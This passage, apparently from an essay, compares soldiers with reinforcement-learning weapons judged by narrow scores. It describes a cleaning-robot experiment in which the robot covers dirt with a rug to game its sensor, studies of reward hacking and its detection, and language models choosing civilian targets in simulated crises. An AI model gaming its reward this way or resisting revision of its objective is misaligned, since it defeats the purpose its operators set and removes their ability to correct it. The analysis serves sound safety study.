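Soldiers care about more than the score their superiors judge them by. The officer who refused to shell a village in the Mekong Delta earned no credit for refusing. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for such behaviour by assuming that people do some work without a bonus. They note that this assumption matters little when a worker has one task but a great deal when there are several, because a badly designed bonus can then destroy effort that the worker would have made without it.

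A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't start with any such effort. If its simulation contained no villages, or contained villages that never affected the reward, nothing in its training taught it to protect them. The economists' remedy of a fixed wage also fails here. A commander on a fixed salary may still divide the day sensibly, but a policy that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing useful. Designers therefore have to build the missing goals into the training in some other way.

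Machines can also optimize a score for longer than soldiers can. Fatigue can make soldiers neglect a village, as Arkin suggests, but it also limits how far they can pursue a body count, because a patrol has to stop and sleep. A fleet of drones working in shifts can operate day and night, so it could come closer to the continued optimization that the theorem describes.

But soldiers also have aims that can make neglect worse. Coastal patrols in South Vietnam seem to have searched crowded fishing grounds partly because that was easier than looking for insurgents. An autonomous weapon has no desire for easier work or medals, so if its designers give it the task of guarding a village, it will not neglect that task for either reason and may well guard better than tired troops.

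Language models are a partial exception. They learn norms from human writing and from later training, so a model may decline to shoot a wounded man even if its orders don't mention the wounded. Experiments so far suggest that such norms help but are unreliable. Clear instructions nearly eliminated invalid sales in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' office task, yet every model in Drinkall's simulated crises chose some civilian targets. Neither experiment put a model in control of a weapon.

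A weapon whose policy is trained on a narrow score is therefore likely to neglect other goals more than a soldier judged by the same score. The larger neglect in Vietnam came from commanders' decisions about where to send troops, and the same commanders would have made those decisions if drones had replaced riflemen.

### Penalties for side effects

The most obvious remedy is to penalize the harm. In the preprint *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tests this on a simulated cleaning robot in a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. It earns a reward for every square that does not look dirty to its sensor, so hiding dirt earns as much as removing it.

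The robot trained only on the sensor reading covered two dirty squares and took nothing to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding a load at the end. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. The sensor's final reading was 23 clean squares for both robots, although the first had done none of the job and the second had done half.

The result also depended on 20 recorded examples of honest cleaning, which Osei gave the second robot and mixed into every round of training. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the examples, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The examples introduced behaviour that the reward alone would probably not have produced, which is part of what conscience or training might do for a person.

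Osei also proves an exact relation for this small world,

proxy = true + cost

where proxy is the number of squares that came to look clean, true is the number of loads delivered, and cost is the number of times the robot hid dirt or failed to deliver what it had picked up. For the first robot this is 2 = 0 + 2, and for the second it is 3 = 2 + 1. The second robot therefore still ended with one load undelivered, which had also improved its sensor score. If designers stopped the robot after a fixed number K of such events, its real performance could never be more than K below its apparent performance. Osei proves this guarantee but did not train a robot under such a limit.

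The relation holds because there are only three ways to make a dirty square look clean, and Osei could list them all. A weapon might make a zone look secure in more ways than anyone could list. The robot also worked in a single fixed layout, with no opponent trying to mislead its sensor. The experiment shows that penalizing a known trick can work when training also shows the machine what to do instead, but it doesn't provide a way to find tricks that nobody anticipated.

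Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found smaller gains in a broader study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which examined 15,247 training episodes in 15 simulated settings, including arcade games and walking robots. Their remedies reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled tests but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. Their detector found about 82 percent of the cases that experts had identified, and about 22 percent of its warnings were false alarms. They expect more difficulty in practice, partly because conditions change and opponents adapt, as is normal in war.

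Instead of listing the harms, designers could penalize every change the weapon makes to its surroundings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot leaves everything outside its objective exactly as it was, a suitable objective will produce real gains. They think this is hard to achieve because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. A general penalty would also discourage a weapon from destroying a bridge both when that is a side effect and when it is the purpose of the mission.

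### Prohibitions and limits

A prohibition does not require finding the right weight. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers who cannot measure a job well should restrict what workers do instead of paying them by results. Similarly, an army could forbid its area-denial weapon to fire until it has given a loud warning and waited a minute. The rule protects farmers even if nobody counts them. It has to be precise, because a weapon trained to prevent crossings could learn to give the quietest and shortest warning that the rule permits.

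A limit on ammunition can change which action scores best. Suppose the weapon has 100 rounds, each of which hits one person. If it fires at once, it will hit about 95 farmers and 5 fighters, leaving the other 45 fighters free to cross. If it warns people first, it needs at most 95 rounds, for 50 farmers and 45 fighters, and only 5 fighters get through. Warning people now scores better even if the score gives no credit for sparing farmers, because each farmer hit uses up a round. With these numbers, warning scores better for any supply between 95 and 900 rounds.

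A time limit helps less. If the 1,000 people arrive evenly over ten hours and the weapon switches off after one hour, it can hit no more than about 95 farmers, but firing immediately still gives it the best score during that hour. A smaller zone similarly reduces the number of people at risk without changing how the weapon treats those who enter.

People can also revise the objective as they see its effects, as Ukraine's defence ministry does when it changes the points for each kind of target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that this is not safe with every robot. In the worst case, a robot destroys something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, people can do better by always scoring whatever matters most at the time and changing the objective before something else matters more. In their model, combining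 such revisions with a robot that leaves unscored things alone would eventually lead to the best possible outcome.

Revising a robot's objective works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and cannot stop them from revising it. Ukraine's ministry has months to notice that its pilots are pursuing the wrong targets, but an area-denial weapon that fires at once could hit all 950 farmers in a morning, before anyone had read the first report.
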